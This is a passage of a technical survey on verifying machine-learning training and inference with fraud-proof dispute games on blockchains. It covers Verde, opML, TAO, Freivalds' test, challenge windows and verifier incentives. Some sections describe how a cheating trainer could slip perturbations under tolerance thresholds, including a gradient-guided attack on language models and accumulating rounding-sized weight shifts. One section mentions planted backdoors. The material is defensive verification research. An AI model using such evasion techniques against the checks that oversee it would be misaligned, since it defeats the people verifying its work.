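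Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage in a different way. The trainer posts one Merkle root per epoch (a pass over the data), learns which segments the verifier will check, and deletes the checkpoints for the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests, which used models of at most 500,000 parameters. But the total number of checks is fixed, so after the last one the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. One fix they suggest is to decide at random whether to check each segment, independently of the others. A trainer who deletes checkpoints also has to re-run more of the training if a full dispute comes later.

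### When the data are missing

A hash shows that data have not changed, but it doesn't show that anyone else can get them. A trainer could post the root of a dataset that it never releases, or that doesn't exist. No challenger could then re-run the training, and an optimistic contract would accept the claim when the challenge period ended.

The contract can't check whether a file is available for download, so it can't verify a complaint about missing data. A dishonest trainer could release the file just after the complaint, making the challenger look dishonest.

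The engineering papers mostly take data availability for granted. Conway and colleagues assume that data are available and leave ensuring this to separate countermeasures. Su and colleagues require the provider to keep its evidence available, and Arun and colleagues assume that the referee has the model's graph, the initial weights and the training data.

A withheld checkpoint matters less when training is bitwise reproducible, because a challenger with the initial weights, the program and the data can recreate every correct state. The challenger can also supply the inputs to the disputed operation, since both sides agree on their hashes. Only a challenger who can't rerun the whole training needs the trainer's checkpoints. In a scheme that tolerates small differences, such as OVIG, nobody but the trainer can produce a state that matches the trainer's hash, so withholding a checkpoint prevents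 the check.

The trainer could post everything to a data layer such as Ethereum's blobs. Ethereum keeps each blob available by encoding it into pieces, any half of which can restore it, and spreading them across its nodes. ForkLog's *Ethereum Increases BLOB Object Limit to 21* (2026) gives the maximum blob space as 2,688 kilobytes per block. A single 96-gigabyte checkpoint would take up all of that space for almost five days. At the target of 14 blobs per block, above which the blob fee rises, posting it would take just over a week.

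Nodes delete blobs after about 18 days, so Ethereum can hold at most about 360 gigabytes at once, fewer than four such checkpoints. Open-1B's 400 billion training tokens, at two bytes each, would fill 800 gigabytes. The Ethereum Foundation's *protocol update 002* (2025) says the design can grow to 48 blobs per block, but its *checkpoint 8* (2026) reports that developers don't see a further increase as a priority until demand picks up. Blobs are more practical when only a small part of a model is trained. One state of OVIG's 24.9 million weights would fill the blob space of 36 blocks, which takes about seven minutes.

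**Unanswered requests.** A contract can copy the rule of Srivastava and colleagues that a trainer who stays silent fails the audit. This costs almost nothing when the trainer only has to post a hash or a small piece of a tensor. It doesn't work for a whole checkpoint, because posting 96 gigabytes at 40 gas per byte would use 3.8 trillion gas, or nine days of full blocks. The person who makes a request should also pay for it, or an attacker could overwhelm an honest trainer with requests.

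**Storage committees.** The contract could accept a claim only if k out of n storage providers sign a statement that they hold the data. The data are available as long as fewer than k members are dishonest, but n − k + 1 members can block an honest trainer by refusing to sign. With five members and four required signatures, the data remain available even if three members are dishonest, but any two can block a claim. Each member needs a full copy, so a hundred checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model would take 48 terabytes across the committee. The signatures don't guarantee that members will hand over the data later, so the scheme also needs a penalty for refusing.

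For a reproducible run on a public dataset, the cheapest solution is probably to rely on existing public copies of the data and the initial model, and to rule against any party that fails to supply other required data when challenged. The checkpoints don't have to be public if someone can afford to repeat the whole run.

### Private data and secret weights

Letting anyone challenge a training run conflicts with keeping its data or weights secret. If the dataset is private, only people who have access to it can re-run the training. Weights are also hard to keep secret, because anyone who has the data, the program and the initial weights can train the same model. Releasing only the checkpoints for an audit doesn't help much, since a checkpoint from late in the run is nearly the finished model. Su and colleagues say that OVIG offers no data privacy during disputes.

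A trainer can limit challenges to named auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement, much as the client chooses the auditors in Srivastava and colleagues' scheme. The guarantee then requires at least one of those auditors to be honest, rather than one honest party anywhere. If the referee is a smart contract, the inputs to the disputed operation still become public, although they are only a tiny part of the weights or data. Each private example also needs to be hashed with a random number that conceals it, as in *ZKBoost*'s commitments.

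Liu and Sharma keep the training method secret by re-running randomly chosen steps on the trainer's own machine. A sealed program there writes a signed record of every step, and each entry includes the hash of the previous one. To save time, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result instead of all the weights. A change that leaves this result intact has to alter many weights, so comparing one randomly chosen weight is likely to reveal it. With 1% of steps re-run, training a model of 2 billion parameters took up to 1.19 times as long. The verifier has to trust that the trainer, who controls the computer, can't tamper with the sealed program.

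The record also includes a quick hash of every run of L consecutive tokens, so that others can search for known texts. Each token d is a number, and the hash is a sum of the tokens times powers of a base a, modulo a large prime p. For neighbouring runs with hashes H1 and H2,

H2 − a·H1 = d(last) − d(first)·a^L (mod p),

where d(first) is the first token of the first run and d(last) is the last token of the second. Anyone who knows a and p can try all 100,000 or so possible values for the first token and see which one gives a valid last token. If the record lists these hashes in order and without further protection, an outsider could therefore reconstruct most of the private text. A cryptographic hash of each run would prevent this, but people who already have a passage could still find out whether the trainer used it.

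*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses cryptographic proofs to avoid that leak. In its private mode, the trainer proves that each batch comes from the committed dataset without revealing which examples are in the batch.

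## Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Suppose a trainer has posted hashes of its training states, and a challenger has repeated the run and ended with different weights. Comparing the two final hashes shows only that at least one party is wrong. To determine which, a contract can require the two parties to trace their disagreement back to one small operation, which the contract then computes.

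### Finding where two runs part

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum worked out this idea in 2011 and called it refereed delegation. A client gives the same program to several untrusted servers and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest. The protocol was for ordinary processors, where a program's state is the contents of its memory and registers. If two servers reach different results, their states must have first differed after some instruction.

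A search by halves finds such an instruction quickly. In this example of an eight-step run, each letter stands for the hash of a state:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | A | B | C | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
| Challenger | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |

The referee first asks both parties for the state after step 4. Their answers differ, so it searches the first half and asks for the state after step 2. Both answer C. It then asks for the state after step 3, and one party answers P and the other D. The referee runs step 3 from C to see whether the result is P or D. This search takes three questions for eight steps and twenty for a million.

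Throughout the search, the parties agree on the state at the left end of the range and disagree on the state at the right end. An honest party agrees only to states it has computed itself, so the left state is correct. When the range has shrunk to one step, the referee runs that step from the correct state and gets the honest party's answer. A dishonest party gains nothing by answering at random, or by switching back to correct states after its first false one, because the search still ends at a step where its claim is false.

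Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner brought the method to blockchains with Truebit, in which a contract acts as the referee. Layer-2 chains such as Arbitrum and Optimism use similar games to settle disputes about their own transactions. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* compares the dispute protocols of Optimism, Arbitrum and Cartesi with a new one, including how well each resists an attacker who enters a dispute under many identities.

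Srivastava and colleagues adapted Truebit's game to training. Their search stops at two neighbouring checkpoints because their judge has a computer that can repeat the training between them, which may be a whole epoch. A contract can repeat only a far smaller piece of the computation, so its search has to continue further.

### Verde: the step, then the operator

Arun and colleagues split the search into two phases. The first finds the training step where the parties diverged, and the second finds the operator within that step, such as one matrix multiplication.

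In the first phase, each party sends the referee a list of checkpoint hashes from its run. The referee finds the first hash that differs and tells both parties. They re-run the stretch before it and send a finer list of hashes. This repeats until neighbouring checkpoints are one step apart. Each new list must start with the agreed hash and end with the party's own disputed hash, so neither party can change the hashes it has already sent.

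The lists here are short, so the referee receives all the hashes at once instead of using binary search. A hundred hashes take up 3.2 kilobytes, and sending them together is quicker than answering seven queries in turn.

With 20 checkpoints per level, each party re-runs under 6% of the training, and a run of a million steps needs five levels. With 100 checkpoints, each party re-runs under 1.1%, and the same run needs three levels. With only two intervals per level, each party would re-run 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... of the training, which adds up to almost all of it.

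In the second phase, each party reruns the disputed step and sends the referee an ordered list of hashes of the step's operation records. The referee checks that each list produces the Merkle root its sender gave in the first phase. It then finds the first hash that differs, and both parties reveal their records for that operation.

The two records can differ in the structure of the graph, an input hash or an output hash. The table shows how the referee would handle four ways of cheating in a simple training step. The program predicts from the weights W, computes the gradient g, updates the momentum from m to m′ and then updates the weights.

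| The cheat | What differs in the record | How the referee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Update the weights from g and skip the momentum | The structure of the graph | It compares both records with the declared program |
| Start the step from a planted momentum | The hash of m, which comes from the previous checkpoint | It asks for a Merkle proof that the tensor belongs to that checkpoint |
| Update the weights with the old m instead of m′ | An input hash that should match an earlier output | It looks up the earlier record, on which both parties agree |
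| Report a false gradient | The hash of g, an output | It computes the gradient itself |

The referee has to find the first record that differs. In the third cheat, the referee relies on the parties' agreement about where m′ came from, and it couldn't do that if they also disagreed about an earlier record.

The referee has to do machine-learning arithmetic only for the last cheat in the table. Arun and colleagues estimate that one operator needs about a hundredth of the computation and data of the full step. In most language models, the largest operator is a matrix product in the attention layers, which the referee can split into matrix-vector products that each need a few dozen megabytes. A client can easily compute these on a laptop, but they would be hard for a smart contract.

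The same procedure works with more than two trainers. The referee groups those who claim the same result and runs disputes between the groups, one after another or as a knockout tournament.

### opML: only the last phase inside an emulated processor

Conway and colleagues narrow the dispute to a single processor instruction, which their contract can emulate with little computation. In the simplest version of opML, a compiler turns the whole machine-learning program into instructions for MIPS, an old and simple processor design. The challenger submits what the processor's state should be halfway through, the trainer agrees or disagrees, and they repeat this on the half that contains the dispute. The contract then runs the one remaining instruction. The challenger wins if its proof for that instruction is valid, and otherwise the trainer wins.

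This version doesn't work for large models. The emulated processor can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, while a Llama model with 7 billion weights takes up about 26. It also can't use a GPU. To report the state halfway through, a party has to run the program on the emulated processor, which Conway and colleagues say is tens or even hundreds of times slower than parallel hardware. At 100 times slower, repeating a 28-day training run would take more than seven years.

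The search therefore has several phases. In the first, each step is a "large instruction", such as one operator of the network, which both parties compute on their GPUs in the normal way. Once they have found the disputed operator, they run only that operator on the emulated processor and search its instructions. For training, Conway and colleagues propose using three phases to find the disputed iteration, then the operator in its forward or backward pass, and then the instruction. This proposal has not yet been tested.

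When a computation has n operators of m instructions each, the parties can first find the disputed operator and then search within it for the disputed instruction. They then emulate only m instructions, and their Merkle trees shrink from a size of about n × m to n + m. A binary search still takes about log₂(nm) rounds, the same as in a single phase.

The game also has to prevent a party from agreeing on an operator's inputs in the first phase and then starting the emulated processor with different ones. opML loads the operator's program into an empty memory image and puts the Merkle root of the agreed inputs in a fixed place. A succinct proof shows the contract that a party built this image correctly. The processor fetches each piece of the inputs by its hash when it needs it, then discards it. At the end, a Merkle proof shows whether the result in the output area matches the one the party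 claimed in the first phase.

This design depends on the GPU program and the emulated one giving exactly the same result. In a dispute, the contract treats the emulated program's result as correct, so any mismatch would make an honest trainer lose. Integer sums are the same in any order, but with floating point the emulated program has to add in the same order as the GPU and round the same way. Software floating point therefore isn't enough unless the GPU code also follows a fixed order, as RepOps does.

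### Counting the rounds

The example is a training run of 2^20 steps (about a million) with 2^13 operators (8,192) in each step. The disputed operator multiplies two 1024 by 1024 matrices, which takes 2^30 multiply-adds. In each round, the trainer splits the disputed range into pieces and posts one hash per piece, and the challenger replies with the number of the first piece whose hash differs from the one it computed. The gas figures assume 21,000 gas per transaction and 40 gas per byte, and leave out storage.

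| Search for | 2 pieces | 16 pieces | 1024 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training step | 20 rounds | 5 | 2 |
| The operator | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| The multiply-add | 30 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 63 rounds | 17 | 7 |
| Hashes posted | 4 KB | 8 KB | 197 KB |
| Gas | 2.8 million | 1.0 million | 8.2 million |

Splitting the disputed computation into 16 pieces each round uses the least gas. With two pieces, most of the gas goes to the 126 transactions, and with 1024 pieces, nearly all of it goes to the hashes. Even the version that uses the most gas needs less than a seventh of one Ethereum block, so time matters more than gas. If each message took an hour, the 63 rounds needed with two pieces would last more than five days, while the seven rounds needed with 1024 pieces would take 14 hours. The challenge period has to be long enough for all the rounds to finish.

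The number of pieces per round doesn't have to match the number of checkpoints the trainer has saved. A trainer that stored the hashes of 1,024 checkpoints can answer ten two-way questions without re-running any training. It has to re-run part of it only when the search moves inside the interval between two checkpoints.

Verde's second phase is harder on a chain than on an ordinary computer because each party would have to post its full list of record hashes. For 8,192 records, that list takes up 262 kilobytes and costs each party 10.5 million gas. A contract can instead compare the two parties' Merkle trees from the root down. If the left branches match, every record under them matches too, so the first difference must be on the right. This search finds the first differing record in 13 rounds.

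### The last step on the chain

Once the parties agree on the two input matrices but not on their product, the referee has to decide who is right. In FP32, each matrix in the example takes up 4 megabytes. Sending one to a contract would use 168 million gas, nearly three full blocks' worth, and a single call can hold only about 2.9 megabytes in memory. The contract therefore needs a way to check the product without seeing all of it.

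The search can continue inside the matrix product. One round with 1,024 pieces finds a row of the output on which the parties disagree, and another finds the column. That leaves one output number, the sum of 1,024 products. A third round finds the first running total on which the parties disagree. To check that step, the contract needs only the agreed total before it, one number from each input matrix and two Merkle proofs of 20 hashes each.

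The third round isn't worth running for 8-bit integers, because the contract can compute the whole sum for about 56,000 gas, at 55 gas per multiply-add. The contract also needs one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, with proofs, which brings the total to under 200,000 gas. The FP32 version needs software floating point and would probably use several times as much gas, which still fits in one transaction.

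Other operators are often easier to check. An optimizer computes each new weight from a few numbers, so the contract can check a disputed weight as soon as the parties have found it.

Splitting a product this way requires the trainer to commit to each tensor as a Merkle tree, with the second input arranged by column, because the contract can't check a single entry against one ordinary hash of the whole matrix. This takes several times as much hashing at every checkpoint. Running totals also need a fixed order of addition, because two honest parties who add floating-point numbers in different orders would report different totals even if their final sums matched.

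**Freivalds' test.** Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found in the 1970s that checking a matrix product is much cheaper than computing it. To check whether C = AB, the referee picks a random vector r and compares

C r with A (B r).

This takes three matrix-vector products. For matrices of size 1024, that is about 3 million multiply-adds instead of a billion.

To see why the test works, let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, some row d of D contains a non-zero entry, say in position j. The test misses the error only if d · r = 0. Suppose the referee does the arithmetic modulo a large prime p and picks each entry of r at random from 0 to p − 1. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one value of r_j makes d · r zero, so the test misses the error with probability at most 1/p. For a prime near 2^61, that is less than one in a billion billion. The trainer must commit to C before anyone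 picks r, because a trainer who knew r could choose a false C that passes.

The test is exact for integers as long as the sums don't overflow. If they wrap around at 32 bits, the referee has to work modulo 2^32, where one random vector catches an error with probability at least one half, so the referee repeats the test with several vectors.

Rounding breaks the test. If A is 1.23 and B is 4.56, their exact product is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61 at three significant digits, so C is 5.61. When r is 3, C r is 16.83 but A (B r) is 16.8264, so an honest result fails. The referee could accept small differences, but then it would also accept small cheats.

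If the training format adds exactly and rounds only once at the end, the trainer can commit to the exact sums before rounding. The referee then tests those sums and checks the rounding of each entry separately. This works for the 8-bit layers of Open-1B and the exact sums of CertiSum, but not for an ordinary FP32 product, which rounds after every addition.

A contract can't run the test directly on matrices of this size. The arithmetic alone would use about 25 million gas at 8 gas per multiply-add, more than the transaction limit, and the contract would still need to read all three matrices. The test is more useful to a referee with a computer. It would also save a challenger most of its arithmetic, but the trainer would have to send the challenger every intermediate matrix.

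One of the parties can instead give the contract a **succinct proof** that the operator, applied to tensors with the agreed hashes, gives a tensor with the claimed hash. The contract verifies the proof for a few hundred thousand gas without receiving the tensors. Proving a whole training run is impractical today, but this proof covers only one operator. A GPU that does ten trillion operations per second takes about 0.2 milliseconds to compute the example product. Even if proving it took a million times as long, it would finish in under four minutes. The proof also has to show that the tensors match their hashes, which may take more computation than proving the product because common hash functions such as SHA-256 are slow to prove.

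Conway and colleagues suggest using proofs to shorten the search as well. If one proof can cover m instructions, a binary search through N instructions takes log₂(N/m) rounds instead of log₂ N. In the example, proving the whole operator would cut the search from 63 rounds to 33, or from seven to four if the trainer posts 1024 hashes per round. Base, a layer-2 chain, already lets challengers dispute an invalid claim about its transactions by submitting proof material for an intermediate state.

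### Has anyone built the referee contract?

When Verde came out, Gensyn said the referee could be a smart contract or a jury of verifiers. Arun and colleagues left the smart-contract referee to future work because the Ethereum Virtual Machine wasn't built for machine learning and has no floating point.

No such contract seems to have appeared since. Gensyn has used Verde in Judge, a system for checking model evaluations, but doesn't describe the referee as running on a chain. Its later software for reproducible inference has no dispute game, and the other party verifies a result by running the whole job again. The Gensyn documentation for version 0.8.0 still describes verification that way.

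opML does have an open-source contract that emulates the disputed instruction, and Conway and colleagues credit Microsoft Research's Agatha with a practical contract-based check of neural networks on public Ethereum. Both were built for running trained models. Agatha searches a computation graph as Verde does, but it has no general-purpose processor below the graph and doesn't support training. The pieces of a contract referee for training therefore exist separately: Verde's records for a full training step, opML's emulated instruction and tensor hashes that open one number at a time. None of these projects reports a dispute over a training run that ended with a contract computing the disputed operation.

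### When honest results agree only approximately

In all these games, two honest parties must get identical bits. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement and runs the game on ordinary FP32 software, which gives slightly different results on different GPUs. Its experiments cover running trained models, not training them.

A model's owner first measures how much honest machines disagree. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs on four types of NVIDIA GPU and compared the outputs of every operator. For each operator, they recorded the whole spread of differences, from smallest to largest, instead of a single limit. They set the thresholds at three times the worst case over all inputs and GPU pairs, and published them with the commitment to the model.

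If a challenger's result differs by more than the thresholds allow, the game starts. The provider splits the model's graph into consecutive slices and posts hashes of each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger re-runs the slices and names the first whose output is outside the thresholds. The challenger thereby accepts all the earlier slices and the inputs to the one it named. The provider then splits that slice, and the game continues until one operator is left.

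Yao and colleagues ran the game on Ethereum's Holesky test network for four models with 1,000 to 5,000 operators each. With two-way splits, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds and used about 2 million gas. Each round added 89,000 gas. A dispute took the challenger 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once. Splitting into more slices reduced the rounds to about three, and they recommend 8 to 12 slices. That is close to the choice that used the least gas in the example above, although they measured time and proof checks instead.

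A dispute over the last operator is harder to settle than in an exact scheme, because the provider and the challenger can both compute it honestly and get different outputs. The challenger can choose between two checks.

The first uses the worst-case rounding error that the floating-point standard allows. In FP32, each addition has a relative error of at most u = 2^-24. For a sum of n numbers, the total error is therefore at most

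γ × (|x1| + |x2| + ... + |xn|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

For 1,024 numbers of size 1, this gives a limit of about 0.06. Rounding errors usually go in both directions and partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, the total error stays below about 0.008 with at least 99.93% probability. Yao and colleagues use this tighter limit. The provider must supply a succinct proof that its output stays within the limit, and loses the dispute if it can't.

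For the two language models tested, the measured differences between honest machines were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits, so a careful cheater could alter an output by more than honest machines differ and still stay within those limits. If the output passes the theoretical limit but not the measured thresholds, the challenger can call a committee. Each member runs the operator, compares the result with the provider's using the measured thresholds, and votes.

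Yao and colleagues tested both checks with an attacker that knew the model and the thresholds. The attacker used gradients to find small changes to the operators' outputs that would push the model towards a chosen wrong answer while each staying within the allowed limits. The targets were grouped by difficulty, and the table shows the attacker's highest success rate in any group.

| Model | Measured thresholds | Rounding limit, errors partly cancel | Rounding limit, worst case |
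|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (language model) | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured thresholds still stopped every attack when Yao and colleagues made them three times looser. The thresholds also caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. This is good evidence that they work against attacks that try to change a single answer, but a different type of attack might do better.

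Large cheats, such as running a smaller model, usually fall far outside the theoretical limit, so a proof can expose them without a committee vote. Catching a cheat small enough to fit within that limit takes an honest majority on the committee as well as an honest challenger, whereas in Verde and opML one honest challenger is enough. The thresholds depend on the GPUs and software used to set them. A new chip or library could put an honest provider's results outside them, so Yao and colleagues suggest approving specific configurations and recalibrating when a new one appears.

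They say the game extends to training by searching the training steps first and then the operators within a step. But training is much harder for a scheme based on tolerance. Two honest runs drift apart over many steps, so a challenger can't find the first bad step by comparing the trainer's checkpoints with its own. It has to restart from the trainer's saved state for every interval it checks. For an 8-billion-weight model trained with the Adam optimizer, that means downloading 96 gigabytes each time.

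Small permitted errors can also add up from step to step. An FP32 weight of 0.016 has a rounding error of up to about 10^-9. A trainer who moved every weight by that amount in a chosen direction at each of a million steps would shift them by 0.001, about 6% of their size, though each move would be within the rounding error an honest trainer could produce. Yao and colleagues found that errors didn't build up through the layers of a model in one pass, but they didn't test whether a trainer could accumulate them over many steps.

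## Challenge periods, bonds and the incentive to check

A fraud proof works only if somebody finds the fraud and submits the proof to the contract before the challenge period ends. The period therefore has to be long enough to re-run the training, and somebody needs a reason to pay for the re-run.

### How long the window has to be

A challenger has to repeat the training, make its moves in the dispute, and get every move onto the chain even if someone is trying to keep it off:

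challenge period ≥ re-run time + dispute time + censorship allowance.

Optimistic rollups, the layer-2 chains that rely on fraud proofs, set the challenge period at about a week. Very little of that time is for computing. On Arbitrum, a validator posts a claim about the chain's state roughly once an hour, and re-running an hour of transactions is quick. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the moves of a dispute take several hours. The rest of the week is a margin in case moves are censored.

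The allowance covers an attacker who holds enough of Ethereum's staked currency to decide which blocks count. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports wide agreement that such an attack could last at most seven days before Ethereum's community responded with a hard fork, a change to the chain's rules.

They also study a cheaper attack, in which someone bribes whoever builds each block to leave out the challenger's transaction. The challenger has to get N moves into T blocks with a budget of D, and the attacker sees each offer before making its own. The challenger does best by offering D/N every time. The attacker can let N − 1 moves through but has to match the offer in all the other blocks, so it needs a budget of at least

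(T − N + 1) × D / N.

Defenders need about $12 million for Arbitrum, assuming about 50,000 blocks in a week, up to 60 moves in a dispute and about $10 billion that an attacker could steal.

An attacker has much less to gain from a training job. Suppose getting a false result accepted is worth $1 million and the dispute takes 17 moves, as in the 16-way search described earlier. The challenger then needs about $340 with a week-long window, or about $2,400 with a one-day window. For most training jobs, one day would be enough against bribery alone, and the full week matters only against someone who can censor all of Ethereum.

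Many dispute contracts also give each side a clock, as in chess. A side's clock runs while it owes a move, and that side loses if the clock reaches zero. A dishonest trainer can use up nearly all its time, so a dispute can last as long as both sides' allowances combined. Arbitrum's documentation gives a worst case of 14 days, in which someone objects at the end of the seven-day window and the dispute takes another seven days.

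### Delay by many false challengers

An attacker can also try to keep a dispute going for months. Arbitrum's first protocol allowed each party to take part in only one dispute at a time. An attacker with N accounts could have used one to back a false claim and the rest to back the correct claim. The first account would then have disputed the others one by one, with each losing on purpose as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that this would have caused a delay of about 2N challenge periods. Arbitrum therefore let only a short list of known parties take part in disputes.

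Arbitrum replaced its earlier dispute protocol with BoLD in February 2025. Under BoLD, a party commits to the whole sequence of states, not only the last one. Every question in the search then has a single correct answer, so any honest party can continue a dispute that another one started. All disputes run at the same time. Each claim has a timer that runs while nobody contradicts the claim, and the contract uses these timers to determine the winner.

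BoLD finishes within two challenge periods, no matter how many false claims the attacker posts. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes an additional two-day grace period in which a security council can step in. The honest side's gas costs, however, grow in proportion to the number of false claims. Cartesi's protocol instead runs a knockout tournament, which costs the honest side less gas but takes longer. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could delay Cartesi for five weeks and BoLD for two weeks.

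BoLD's method should also work for reproducible training, where all honest challengers compute the same states. It would not work with a tolerance-based scheme such as TAO, because two honest challengers would compute slightly different states and could not finish each other's disputes.

For opML, Conway and colleagues prove a bound of

Te + (m − 1) × Td,

where Te is the time to run the computation, Td is the longest a single dispute can take, and m is the number of verifiers. In the worst case, all but one of the verifiers are malicious and start disputes one after another. The bound assumes that nobody can censor transactions. For a 30-day training run with 11 verifiers and three-day disputes, it comes to 60 days. If anyone can register, the attacker can add as many verifiers as it can afford bonds for, and the bound has no fixed limit. A contract for training should therefore run its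 disputes in parallel.

### A 30-day run

Suppose a trainer takes 30 days to train a model, and a challenger has equally fast hardware. With 100 saved checkpoints and seven rounds of messages, the dispute takes about a day. The table gives the challenge period, in days, that each kind of challenger needs.

| Challenger | Re-run after the end | Dispute | Censorship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts when the run ends | 30 | 1 | 7 | 38 |
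| Starts at the end, with 30 clusters | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Follows the run, one day behind | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

The 30 clusters can work in parallel if the trainer has committed to a checkpoint for every day and published it. Each cluster loads one day's starting state, re-runs that day and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If every result matches, the whole run is correct. The total computation is the same as for one cluster, but every day now needs an honest checker. If honest parties check only 29 of the days, cheating on the remaining day succeeds.

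A challenger can also check the training while it is still running. The trainer posts a commitment each day, and the challenger re-runs that day's training while the trainer works on the next day's. When the run ends, the challenger has only one day of training left to check. The challenger would also catch cheating from day 4 on day 5, before the trainer continues a worthless run for 25 more days. If the training is bitwise reproducible, the challenger needs only the trainer's hashes.

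Following works only if the challenger knows about the job from the start and can keep up. A challenger running at half the trainer's speed is 30 days behind when the run ends.

### Using a model before it is final

Only the contract has to wait for the challenge period to end. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) notes that Arbitrum's users are not expected to wait out the dispute period, because they can rely on the recorded order of transactions and a deterministic program. Similarly, a client who has re-run the training, or who trusts someone who has, can tell whether the weights are correct without waiting.

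Other clients can still test the model during the window and use it where they can reverse a mistake, but the contract should hold back the trainer's fee. A client can also begin fine-tuning the model if it is prepared to discard the new version. The second job's window can overlap with the first, but the fine-tuned model becomes final only when both windows have closed.

Nobody can recall published weights once people have downloaded them. If a challenger later proves that the trainer planted a backdoor, the contract can take the bond and refund the client, but the faulty model stays in circulation. Allen and colleagues point out that published weights help both researchers and people who want to misuse the model. A client who plans an open release should therefore wait until the challenge period ends. Publishing late checkpoints so that challengers can work in parallel carries the same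 risk. Followers avoid it by computing the states themselves.

Once the challenge deadline passes, the contract accepts the result permanently, even if someone finds fraud a day later. A contract could pay the fee on time but keep the bond for another year, so that a late fraud proof would still cost the trainer money. At 4% interest, having a $100,000 bond locked up for a year costs the trainer $4,000.

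### The verifier's dilemma

A challenger earns a reward only if the trainer has cheated. If trainers are nearly always honest, checking them loses money, so challengers stop and cheating becomes safe. Loi Luu and colleagues described this problem in 2015 and called it the verifier's dilemma. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, point out that it still affects rollups such as Base and Arbitrum, which let anyone become a validator but usually pay nothing for checking claims that turn out to be correct.

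Conway and colleagues model the problem as a game between a trainer and one challenger. These are their variables, with example values for a training run:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of doing or repeating the computation | $10,000 |
| R | Challenger's reward for catching a cheat | $50,000 |
| L | Challenger's loss if a false result stands | $50,000 |
| B | Trainer's gain from a cheat that nobody catches | $20,000 |
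| S | Trainer's stake, lost if caught | $100,000 |

Each cell below gives the challenger's payoff, then the trainer's:

| | Trainer cheats | Trainer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger checks | R − C, −S | −C, −C |
| Challenger doesn't check | −L, B | 0, −C |

No fixed pair of choices by the trainer and the challenger is stable. If the trainer is always honest, the challenger does better by not checking, and then the trainer does better by cheating. If the challenger always checks, the trainer does better by being honest. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

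Let q be the probability that the trainer cheats. The challenger is indifferent when

q(R − C) + (1 − q)(−C) = −qL, so q = C / (R + L).

Let v be the probability that the challenger checks. The trainer is indifferent when

−vS + (1 − v)B = −C, so v = (B + C) / (B + S).

Conway and colleagues' theorem has R + S in the last denominator, but their proof gives B + S.

With the example values, the trainer cheats 10% of the time and the challenger checks 25% of the time. A false result therefore gets through in 7.5% of runs.

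Raising the trainer's stake reduces cheating in this model only if it pays for a larger reward, because S does not appear in the formula for q. With a stake of $1 million and the same reward, the trainer still cheats 10% of the time. The challenger checks only 3% of the time because the trainer has more to lose, so false results get through slightly more often. To bring cheating down to 1%, R + L would have to be $1 million, a hundred times the cost of the run.

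Adding challengers does not help either. The trainer cares only about the chance that at least one of them checks, and is still indifferent between cheating and training honestly when that chance is 25%. With ten challengers, each would check about 2.8% of the time. If those who catch a cheat share the reward, the cheating rate rises to about 12%, because each challenger can hope that another will check. Conway and colleagues also calculate that a system with ten verifiers is 99.9% secure even if each has a 50% chance of being malicious. This assumes that every non-malicious verifier checks.

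The model leaves out the fee that an honest trainer earns. If the fee is $12,000 and is included in the $20,000 that a successful cheat receives, checking 15% of the time is enough to make the trainer indifferent between cheating and training honestly. Real trainers also have reputations to protect and are unlikely to choose at random whether to cheat. But the basic problem is harder for training than for rollups, because checking a run costs as much as doing it.

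### Planted errors and attention challenges

In a small share of jobs, Truebit requires the person doing the work to submit a wrong result on purpose, and anyone who catches it wins a jackpot. Challengers can't tell in advance which jobs contain a planted error, so they have a reason to check even if nobody ever cheats. For training, the trainer could alter one checkpoint slightly, which nobody would notice without re-running the training steps next to it.

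If a share e of jobs contains a planted error and finding one wins a jackpot J, checking is profitable when eJ exceeds C, the cost of a re-run. If a re-run costs $10,000 and one job in ten has an error, the jackpot must exceed $100,000, so the average payout per job is more than the full price of a re-run. The trainer also knows where the error is and could tip off a friend to claim the jackpot.

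opML relies on a penalty instead, which it calls an attention challenge:

1. The trainer posts a hash of its own address and the result, without revealing the result.
2. Each challenger computes the result and hashes it with its own address. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the challenger has to respond on the chain.
3. The trainer reveals the result, and anyone can dispute it in the usual way.
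4. If the contract accepts the result, the trainer can report challengers who should have responded and didn't, or who responded wrongly. Each one loses an amount G. Half goes to the trainer and the contract burns the rest.

A lazy challenger can't tell whether it has to respond, because that depends on a result it hasn't computed. Let p be the probability that a challenger has to respond. Checking is worth qR − C, and not checking is worth −qL − pG. The difference is

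q(R + L) + pG − C,

which is positive for every q if pG > C. A registered challenger then does better by checking even if the trainer never cheats, and the trainer does better by being honest.

Conway and colleagues calculate that the attention challenge adds about $0.002 to a language-model request that costs $0.001 to compute, given a 0.1% chance of having to respond and a $1 deposit. For the $10,000 training run, the chance of having to respond can be 100%, because one transaction costs little by comparison. The penalty then only has to exceed $10,000. Locking up a $10,000 deposit for 39 days at 4% a year costs about $43.

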